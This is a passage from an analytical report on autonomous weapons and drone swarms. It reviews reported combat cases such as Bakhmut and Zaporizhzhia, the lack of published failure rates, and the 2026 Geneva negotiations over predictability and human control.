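Patriot also shows that hand-written code can fail because of an unnoticed detail. Its software counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value of 0.1. Binary cannot represent a tenth exactly, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million and the clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud missile travelling at about 1,700 metres per second covers more than 500 metres in that time. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had been running for over 100 hours searched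 the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

This error was deterministic, and anyone who knew about it could calculate its size by hand. Formal verification could have caught this kind of flaw if engineers had specified how accurate the clock must remain and for how long.

### Early reports of swarms

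Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, found that no one had yet used a true swarm in battle. Journalists often use the word for any large drone attack. The drones in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan followed programmed routes or remote commands and did not communicate with one another. A Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy used many remotely controlled aircraft, and the drones in an Indian "swarm" demonstration did not interact. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense released more than 100 small Perdix drones that made some decisions without human help, but Verbruggen did not regard them as a fully developed swarm either.

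One American test came close to the readable control that advocates of simple rules want. In December 2020, researchers in the US military's Golden Horde programme tested two weapons with swarming technology, whose algorithms chose behaviours from a programmed playbook to suit the surroundings. Verbruggen reports that the mission failed because the weapons bombed the wrong target. This failure shows that a list of approved tactics does not guarantee the intended effect, even with only two weapons, though it does not establish that the playbook was at fault.

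In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person on its own.

Two months later, during the fighting in Gaza, Israeli forces used a group of small drones to find, identify and attack Hamas fighters, according to *New Scientist* and the Israeli press, which described it as the first combat use of a drone swarm. If the label is accurate, the drones coordinated, but the public accounts do not establish how they did so, whether their target recognition was learned, or how much a person decided before each attack. The case is therefore evidence of little more than an army's use of something it calls a swarm.

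### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The first detailed claim that autonomous drones had killed soldiers came from a manufacturer, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told *New Scientist* in June 2026 about a test two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which the drones searched for and attacked targets without any connection to an operator. The drones sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

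Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the ten drones a small swarm, but gives no evidence that they coordinated. They may have shared information with each other without a link to an operator, or each may have searched alone, which would make them a salvo rather than a swarm. Journalists attribute the targeting to onboard AI. The AI was probably trained on data, since engineers usually build recognition software that way, but the developer has released neither the software nor its training data.

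People decided where to send the drones and when to switch them to the autonomous mode. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. This is a strong claim that the effects are predictable, and it resembles the reasoning of someone who lays a minefield. It depends on there being no civilians in the area, rather than on the drones' ability to distinguish a soldier from a civilian. People have to establish that the area is clear before launch, and this may change afterwards.

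The reported results do not fully support the claim either. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets. Several may have attacked the same target, which can easily happen when drones don't coordinate, and others may have crashed or found nothing. The later flights could record what lay on the ground, but not what each drone had detected before it struck or whether anything had escaped.

The test was apparently a one-off. One academic cited by Tom's Hardware inferred that it must have shown that drones are more effective with people involved. That is possible, but Ukraine's ban on using AI for the final stage of an attack on people could also explain why the test was not repeated. Officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax that rule. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, still requires a person at the last step, according to an earlier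 report in Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A later case left physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer's *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), describes what drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team concluded from the wreckage of this and other attacks on the city.

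The drones had cameras and commercial Nvidia minicomputers, but no antennas. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so investigators could see that it held images of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise, including propane tanks. They believe that people sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that it chose its exact target there, most likely the tanks.

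All of these findings come from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters did photograph the computers inside two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The missing antennas also support the claim of autonomous targeting, because a pilot cannot control a drone without a radio link, but such a drone could still fly to coordinates without choosing a target. The main evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore the investigators' reading of the code.

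The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza. Radio silence makes coordination less likely but does not rule it out, since the six drones in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments coordinated using only their own cameras. Nobody has reported such behaviour in Zaporizhzhia, where the group is better described as a salvo.

The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the immediate cause of the deaths was a failure to avoid an obstacle, rather than a learned network's error in selecting a target. The drone may have recognised the tanks correctly. A verified collision monitor of the kind described earlier might have kept it away from the wall, but it would then have flown on to attack propane tanks at a civilian petrol station.

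People had also made the most important choice, which was where to send the drone. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its experimental drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A drone with a few hand-written rules would have endangered the same people if its operators had sent it to the same place. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The same is true of someone who sets a sea mine to react to large ships, except that this drone's operators had chosen one address.

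The Molniya's software reportedly searched for things to hit, and nothing in the published findings suggests that it also checked for people and called off the attack if it found them. Such a check would give a drone a real advantage over an artillery shell, which cannot change course when someone walks into its path. Supporters of such weapons cite this advantage when they argue that a drone able to examine its target is safer than a shell.

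Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May, according to Ukrainian officials. Some did not explode and remained largely intact. Verbruggen had warned in 2021 that failed members of a swarm could endanger civilians much as unexploded cluster munitions do, and these drones pose that danger even though they are not a swarm. Ukraine is also conducting tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI that selects its own targets, and has reported no deaths from those tests.

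### A Swedish test with a human-drawn map

A test reported in September 2026 put more emphasis on limits that people set beforehand. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and successfully bombed it, but relied on a map drawn by a person. The test used only one drone, so it provides no evidence about swarms.

A monitor can enforce a boundary of this kind. If the map is right and the drone's position estimate is accurate, people outside the boundary are safer regardless of how the recognition software performs. For the area inside, the person who drew the boundary has to either rely on that software or be sure that no civilians are there.

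One success is weak evidence of how often the drone would succeed. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 5%.

### Hawks and doves

Military research in China has also drawn on animal behaviour, though often that of predators instead of insects. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation of this work, published on 24 January 2026, covered autonomous swarms of drones and robots, according to CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026). In one project, engineers at Beihang University modelled defending drones on hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable prey, and attackers on the way doves or pigeons evade hawks. When five defending drones met five attackers, they destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds, according to BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*. The engineers received a patent in April 2024.

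This appears to have been a simulation. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, another summary of the investigation, describes the project as a way to model clashes between swarms, and neither summary mentions real aircraft. The Inbox.lv summary also cites Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, who thinks the main challenge is to make such algorithms work on real drones in realistic combat.

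The result depends on both sides' rules. Hawks that beat simulated doves in 5.3 seconds may do much worse against an opponent that follows different rules. An enemy who knows that the hawks attack the most vulnerable aircraft could use a cheap one as bait.

The speed of the encounter would also limit human control. An operator who took three seconds to check each target could have checked only one of the five doves before the fight ended. People would have to approve the whole engagement in advance. That may be acceptable when every object in the airspace is an enemy drone, but the Patriot crews in Iraq were operating among many friendly aircraft.

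It is unclear whether the hawks' controller was simple. Journalists write that the engineers "trained" the drones, but they use that word for both hand-written rules and machine learning. "Attack the most vulnerable aircraft" sounds like a short rule, but applying it requires software that measures vulnerability from sensor readings. Other Chinese teams have adapted algorithms modelled on ants, sheep, coyotes and whales. Since about 2020, Chinese swarm research has moved from preset rules, such as those for flocking, towards controllers that learn by trial and error, so readers can infer little about how a project's software works from an animal in its name.

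Patent counts are a better measure of the effort to develop swarms than of its success, because a patent does not require a working swarm. Chinese defence companies, military institutes and universities linked to the armed forces have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022. About 60 such patents appeared in the United States in the same period, and Chinese organisations filed at least ten of those.

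### One soldier, 200 drones

The largest recent claim about real aircraft came in January 2026, when the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology and said that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays the broadcast through the *South China Morning Post*, quotes the researcher Xiang Xiaojia as saying that the drones coordinate through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". They can reportedly divide up reconnaissance, jamming, decoy and attack tasks, and keep searching an area when an enemy jams their signals.

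If this description is accurate, the drones were a swarm, which the ones in Zaporizhzhia probably were not. CCTV credited their abilities to extensive training in simulators and real flights, so their software was also partly learned. It is unclear from the broadcast whether that training covered target recognition.

According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, "control" here probably means that the operator sets objectives and watches while software plans the routes and prevents collisions. Nobody could fly 200 aircraft by hand if the software failed. DroneXL also says the test almost certainly took place under controlled conditions. The American OFFSET exercise involved 103 vehicles, which suggests that supervising 200 is plausible, but not that one person could judge 200 targets.

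Even a low error rate would likely lead to some wrong attacks in a group of this size. If each of 200 drones had a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object, two would do so on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance that none did would be only 13%. Drones with the same recognition software would often make the same mistake about the same object, so a real swarm might make no errors on most missions and many on a few.

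The evidence for other claims has similar limits. The state-owned company CETC says that one person can control 96 of its drones, and its engineers told Chinese state television that the drones can complete a mission together with "zero signal". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, finds some support for this in progress by civilian companies, but that evidence is indirect. EurAsian Times (2026) describes a range test in which drones from the Atlas swarm system picked out a command vehicle from three very similar targets and hit it. A system that chose at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the right target.

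Sweden also claims that software from its army and the defence company Saab lets one operator control up to 100 drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech*. A later version might let the drones carry bombs, and an ordinary soldier could then order an attack without a trained drone pilot.

In May 2026, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China reported that their simulated swarm had destroyed 100% of its targets. The drones represent the battlefield as a network of threats, terrain and friendly aircraft, and use it to infer where a target has gone after they lose contact. This detailed model of the world makes their controller nearly the opposite of a minimal-cognition controller. DroneXL is skeptical of the perfect score because a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong in combat. The experiments with small laboratory robots support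 that skepticism.

### Simple flight and learned recognition

From a distance, many of these weapons look like a simple flying machine with a learned recogniser attached. If that were the usual design, insect-inspired rules might make the flight easier to predict while the choice of target remained opaque. The public evidence supports only part of this description:

| Case | Did the machines coordinate? | Was the targeting learned? | What people decided beforehand |
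|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde test, 2020 | Designed to, with two weapons | Not established | The playbook of tactics |
| Gaza, 2021 | Reported, without details | Not established | Not established |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Called a swarm, without evidence | Probably | The area and the autonomous mode |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably not | Yes, according to Ukrainian investigators | The petrol station and the types of object |
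| Swedish test, 2026 | Single drone | Not established | The map |
| Hawks and doves | Modelled as teams | Not established | The scenario and the model of each side |
| China's 200 drones | Claimed | Not established | Probably the objectives |

The drone in Zaporizhzhia fits best, because people programmed its destination and it reportedly used learned recognition only near the end of its flight. But its navigation was not minimal, because it compared its camera images with stored images of the ground, which amount to a map. Hand-written software may have done this, but that would not make the comparison an insect-like reflex.

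Learned recognition is also common in weapons that are not autonomous. Kramer explains that earlier Russian and Ukrainian drones use AI for the "last mile", when the drone follows a target that a remote pilot has already selected. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both countries have also used drones in combat that navigate with AI. Simple flight and learned recognition are therefore less clearly separated than the description suggests, and according to the Chinese claims, coordination is learned too.

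There is no public evidence that any of the combat cases involved a swarm controlled by a few insect-inspired rules. Such a weapon may exist, since an onlooker could not identify its algorithm by watching it and armies have reasons to keep it secret. For now, the only combat evidence about very simple controllers comes from the older weapons, which mostly worked alone.

### Missing failure rates and test data

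Nobody can calculate an error rate for any of the recent weapons, because their users have not published the number of launches. If Russia flew 50 autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia between May and July, three deaths would mean a much higher rate of deaths per launch than if it flew 5,000. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times a drone attacked something other than its intended type of target, including mistakes that hurt no one.

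Manufacturers could publish test results without revealing how a weapon works. Useful figures would include how often the target-recognition software confused civilian and military vehicles, how its accuracy changed in smoke or at dusk, and how many drones failed to return, land or destroy themselves. For a swarm, the results would also need to cover groups of different sizes and groups that had lost some of their drones. Without such figures, commanders and lawyers outside the programme have to rely on the developer's claims about what the weapon will do.

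The failures that become public tend to come from procurement disputes and accidents. DroneXL reports that in the US Replicator programme, an effort to field large numbers of autonomous drones and boats, target-recognition software on uncrewed boats failed during military drills, and one boat drifted away after its steering failed. These reports do not show that American systems are worse than Chinese ones, because tests are meant to find faults and Chinese state television is unlikely to broadcast failures.

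Attacks are also difficult to investigate. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, so outsiders may be unable to check whether an attack was lawful. The older Patriot cases are better documented because inquiries could question the crews and examine the equipment. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what they did partly because the drone's computer was unencrypted. Its code could show which objects the drone was meant to find, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that nobody may be able to reconstruct what such a drone detected before it struck.

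## What the Geneva talks say about predictability and human control

In July 2026, the draft that diplomats were negotiating in Geneva had four technical requirements for autonomous weapons, namely predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means that a weapon keeps records, which investigators need after an attack to reconstruct what it detected. The report the diplomats adopted on 4 September contains none of these requirements. It keeps a definition of the weapons, some prohibitions and a requirement of human control, but with significant changes to their wording.

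### Decisions by consensus

The GGE took over from informal talks in 2017. After each session, the chair drafts a report, which the member states then adopt by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. The CCW has 128 member states, and any of them can block a text by objecting. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists the observers who also take part as states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups. They can argue for a clause but cannot block one. An adopted report therefore contains what the most reluctant governments would accept, and a clause can be dropped even if most participants support it.

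The group's early results were general, such as the 2019 guiding principles recorded in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Later that year the CCW's members asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They did not specify whether the instrument should be a treaty or a political declaration.

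The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recalls this in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what kind of control this meant. It wanted people to have meaningful control over each attack.

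The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out both a machine that uses force with no human control and a person who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation. In 2016 the group listed the conditions for meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; time to act; and accountability. On this view predictability is part of human control, because people cannot control a weapon if they don't know what it will do.

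Many states adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The chair's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the type and amount of control to vary with the situation. A side event at the final session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

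### Changes between December and September

The main comparison is between the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, the draft report of July 2026 and the report that the group adopted in September:

| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components | "Functionally integrated" components | Weapons and components "operating together"; adds loss of life |
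| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban on use | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL |
| Human control | Human judgement and control, with five measures | Human judgement and control, with four measures | "Control and human judgment", with fewer safeguards |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of the four terms | All four | None of the four |

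None of these texts is a treaty, so deleting a clause does not repeal existing law. But further talks will start from the adopted report, and governments that want to restore a clause will have to persuade the others again.

### The definition

The first versions of the rolling text had a short definition, which in July 2024 covered a weapon system that can select and engage a target after activation without further intervention by a human operator. Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a sign of growing agreement. By November 2024 the wording covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. The December 2025 text required a system to identify, select and engage, which is narrower if read literally. For example, if a person identifies ten vehicles and a drone chooses which of them to attack, the drone selects and engages but arguably does not identify.

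The December text also specified that a system still counted if a human operator had set its target parameters in advance, or if someone used it only to damage objects or cause injury.

The adopted definition keeps the three functions but covers systems capable of performing them "in a way that results in loss of life". A law expert from Nottingham University had objected to an earlier version with a similar emphasis, because IHL protects civilian objects as well as lives. The word "capable" limits the effect of the change, since on a natural reading a drone that could kill people is still covered when its user sends it to destroy an empty vehicle. However, the definition might not cover a small interceptor that can only disable other drones.

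The other new phrase is "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares it with the earlier requirement of functional integration. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could cover much looser networks, in which one machine detects a target, another checks it and a third attacks, and the machines may swap roles. The chair said the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts this and warns that states might have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

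### Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit

The December text prohibited using autonomous weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This clause dealt most directly with predictability, and it concerned the effects of an attack rather than how the weapon works internally.

The clause contained two separate conditions. If a commander orders a drone to attack any truck it detects within one square kilometre over the next 20 minutes, the boundary and the time limit restrict the effects, but the commander can anticipate them only by also knowing which trucks are likely to be there. The clause did not specify how accurate the forecast must be. Singapore argued during the final week that IHL concerns expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

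The July draft still contained the prohibition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, called the prohibition essential because it puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

The clause was still in dispute on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts rather than official records, Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used", which it described as a change of style. It also wanted to add a passage from 2019 about considering risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. The United States had technical concerns about the clause and thought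 it overlapped with neighbouring clauses. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended the language of prohibition, and the chair postponed the question.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with international law. The group's summary does not mention the separate clause on effects. Even without that clause, international humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The clause would have made it harder for a government to argue that it can meet this duty even if it cannot anticipate what its weapon will do.

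### Human judgement and control

Under the December text, people had to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with international law. States should do this through measures that included:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects
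- a bar on significant changes to the mission's parameters by the system itself without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to "military objects"

The ICRC understood the last restriction to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. The restriction was missing from the July draft, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. By the final week, the draft no longer contained the limit on the number of engagements either.

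The chair then changed the wording to "control and human judgment". United Nations transcripts from that week show why governments disagreed about the order. Israel said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could be read as requiring continuous human control of the weapon. It pointed out that people can also exercise judgment when they design a system, set its parameters, activate it or plan a mission. The United Kingdom supported the new order because it thought direct human control was only one of several kinds of control. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft also made clear that human beings exercise the control.

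One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where incoming threats may arrive within seconds. The ICRC said that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which may not require direct control of the weapon itself.

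Governments also disagreed about whether all the measures were required or whether states could choose among them. According to the ICRC, all of them were necessary, although the details would vary and the draft set no maximum area or time. Canada did not consider them existing obligations or think they all had to be applied together, and it wanted each state to choose according to its circumstances. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

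On 3 September a revised draft added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider. Sri Lanka warned that a state could then call human judgement unfeasible in intense fighting and leave an algorithm unmonitored. The warning matters because intense fighting is when an operator has the least time and information.

In den Bosch says the adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Human Rights Watch reports that the text no longer refers to ethical considerations and covers only international humanitarian law, not all international law. Some measures remain, but France said the missing elements include limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of practical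 guidance on applying human judgement and control.

### Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability

The December text used none of these four terms. It stated that people should understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects, and that states should achieve this through testing, realistic simulations and training. In a March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore the language on predictability. It argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave.

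By July the draft contained all four requirements. It also called for the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. This clause applied to the weapon itself, and the ICRC regarded it as complementary to the ban on unpredictable effects, which applied to the results of using the weapon.

Nobody had agreed on what the four terms meant. The expert from Nottingham University proposed definitions:

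| Term | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording and keeping inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them |
| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects |
| Predictability | Being able to anticipate outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions |
| Explainability | Being able to understand inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions |

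These definitions would have made the clause easier to apply, but they do not specify how high the probability must be or who must be able to understand the weapon.

On 3 September the chair removed explainability and kept the other three terms. He said he had tried to clarify the terms in a United Nations meeting that morning, because some governments objected that the terms were not agreed IHL concepts and had no shared interpretation. The United States still preferred to delete the clause but was willing to work on the ideas behind it. It also wanted clearer wording that the purpose of the surrounding measures was compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion and said it was unclear what standards the terms set, especially "traceable".

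Türkiye wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably" before "predictable". It said that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems, and that nobody can guarantee it for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was impossible, but argued that people must be able to predict a system's behaviour to some degree to anticipate its effects. It also saw no way to ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a state that could not predict the effects of its weapons could comply with IHL, for example when estimating collateral damage.

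Pakistan's position answers Türkiye's objection, because a requirement can be less than absolute and still exclude a weapon that behaves erratically. The American and Israeli objection is harder to answer, because a requirement with no agreed threshold can mean very different things to different governments. However, the same is true of "control" and "judgment", which both governments accepted.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report has none of the four terms, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The report still requires that people can understand the use of the weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is closer to the December text than to the July draft. A government can claim to understand a weapon in this general sense without showing that its targeting software is predictable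 or that it keeps a record of what it detected.

### Cuts to the rules on design and modification

The group also removed clauses about weapons before they reach the battlefield. Under the December text, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The chair deleted this clause on 3 September because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

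Another December clause required people to take the rules into account in the design, development and use of the weapons. Russia called it redundant. Brazil replied that design is the most critical phase, because it determines whether a state can comply later. Pakistan said that delegations could accept some redundancy. The references to design and development were removed.

The December text also recommended a new legal review whenever a modification significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The United States could not accept the version in the September draft. American delegates said the group needed more time to decide when and how such reviews should take place. France later listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements. The omission matters for any weapon that runs on software, because an update can change its behaviour without visibly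 changing the machine.

### What governments and campaigners want

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states that support negotiating binding rules. Seventy of these are members of the CCW, about 55% of its membership. Support grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The number had passed 70 by the March 2026 session, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026).

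Many of these governments support a "two-tier" approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Austria said that only negotiations with a clear aim, not another mandate for discussion, would resolve the remaining disputes. However, a majority cannot impose a treaty under consensus rules, and many of the states most likely to use these weapons are not part of that majority.

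The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For the second group, it proposed banning any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces, criminals or terrorists would obtain them. Nevertheless, it called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

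Stop Killer Robots agrees about weapons that target people. It told the group that measures for meaningful human control must be obligatory, and that states should prohibit any system for which they cannot carry out those measures. It also objected to losing explainability, which it considers essential to understanding how a system functions. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) described the coming Review Conference as an "inflection point" for turning common ground into action.

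The United States follows its own policy on human control, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Sari (2026) notes that the Directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves for an operator.

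The Directive calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and for weapons that complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders intend. If a weapon cannot stay within those limits, it should stop or request further human input. The Directive therefore does not reject predictability, and its requirements are in some ways more specific than the adopted Geneva text. But they bind only the US military, and the American government can change them on its own.

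In September the United States praised the new definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted a multi-year mandate, with small groups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It said its priority was to clarify how existing international humanitarian law applies.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It accepts human control as an important element of compliance, but thinks each state should decide the form and method of that control. If each state did so, an outsider would have little basis for judging whether a state's control was adequate.

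China supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all sides. In a 2022 working paper, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Its criteria for unacceptable weapons included being impossible for people to stop once started, killing indiscriminately, and learning from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban based on these criteria could prohibit an extreme kind of unpredictable weapon but still allow most weapons that armies are developing.

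### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The elements leave open whether a future instrument would be legally binding.

At the preparatory meeting in September, governments disagreed about the next mandate. Switzerland wanted negotiations towards a legally binding instrument and opposed just extending the old mandate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but was ready to work on any that could win consensus. In further talks by consensus, opponents of binding rules would have the same power over the text as before. They could try to remove more clauses, and supporters of the July draft could try to restore the ones the group deleted.

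The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block them, but they do not create binding rules for weapons. Stop Killer Robots reports that 156 states supported resolution 80/57 in 2025, which called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In the resolution, the General Assembly also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

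States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and India, which prefers further discussion, both warned against splitting the work between forums.

### Swarms and learned controllers in the texts

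Neither the December text nor the definition the group adopted mentions swarms. Both cover combinations of weapons and components, whatever kind of software coordinates them. Nigeria praised the draft definition as "technologically neutral", according to a United Nations transcript.

The December text came closest to separating simple controllers from learned ones in a measure that mentioned real-time machine learning. The measure applied to systems that change their own mission parameters during use, by whatever means. It would therefore have restricted some simple controllers, such as a short hand-written rule that lets a drone extend its own search area when it finds nothing, while leaving many learned ones unrestricted, such as neural networks that stay fixed after training. The text also asked states to reduce bias in data sets, which matters mainly for learned software, but it did not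 treat such software as a separate class.

Russia and the United States disagreed about the December text's statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". American delegates objected that some rules, such as the CCW's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on technology. Russia answered that the technology may affect how the law applies, but not whether it applies. Under either view, states could write a special rule for swarms or for learned controllers, but these texts do not contain one.

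Some participants have distinguished between learning and deterministic systems. Türkiye singled out learning systems when it objected to absolute predictability, and Stop Killer Robots singled out deterministic ones when it discussed simulation. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, comes closest to the argument for simple controllers. It says that operators of older defensive weapons with fixed, simple target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, are more likely to understand what might trigger an attack. It contrasts these weapons with newer ones that use AI, recognise more complex targets, move around more or cooperate in swarms.

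PAX's argument is about simple target profiles, not simple rules for coordinating a group. It also depends on where people use the weapon, since its older examples are used near operators who can observe the surroundings and switch the weapon off.

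## Whether a swarm can meet a human-control standard

Diplomats in Geneva agreed that people must control autonomous weapons, but they did not work out what this means for machines that divide a task among themselves. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people can control such a group and about what counts as the weapon.

### One weapon or a hundred

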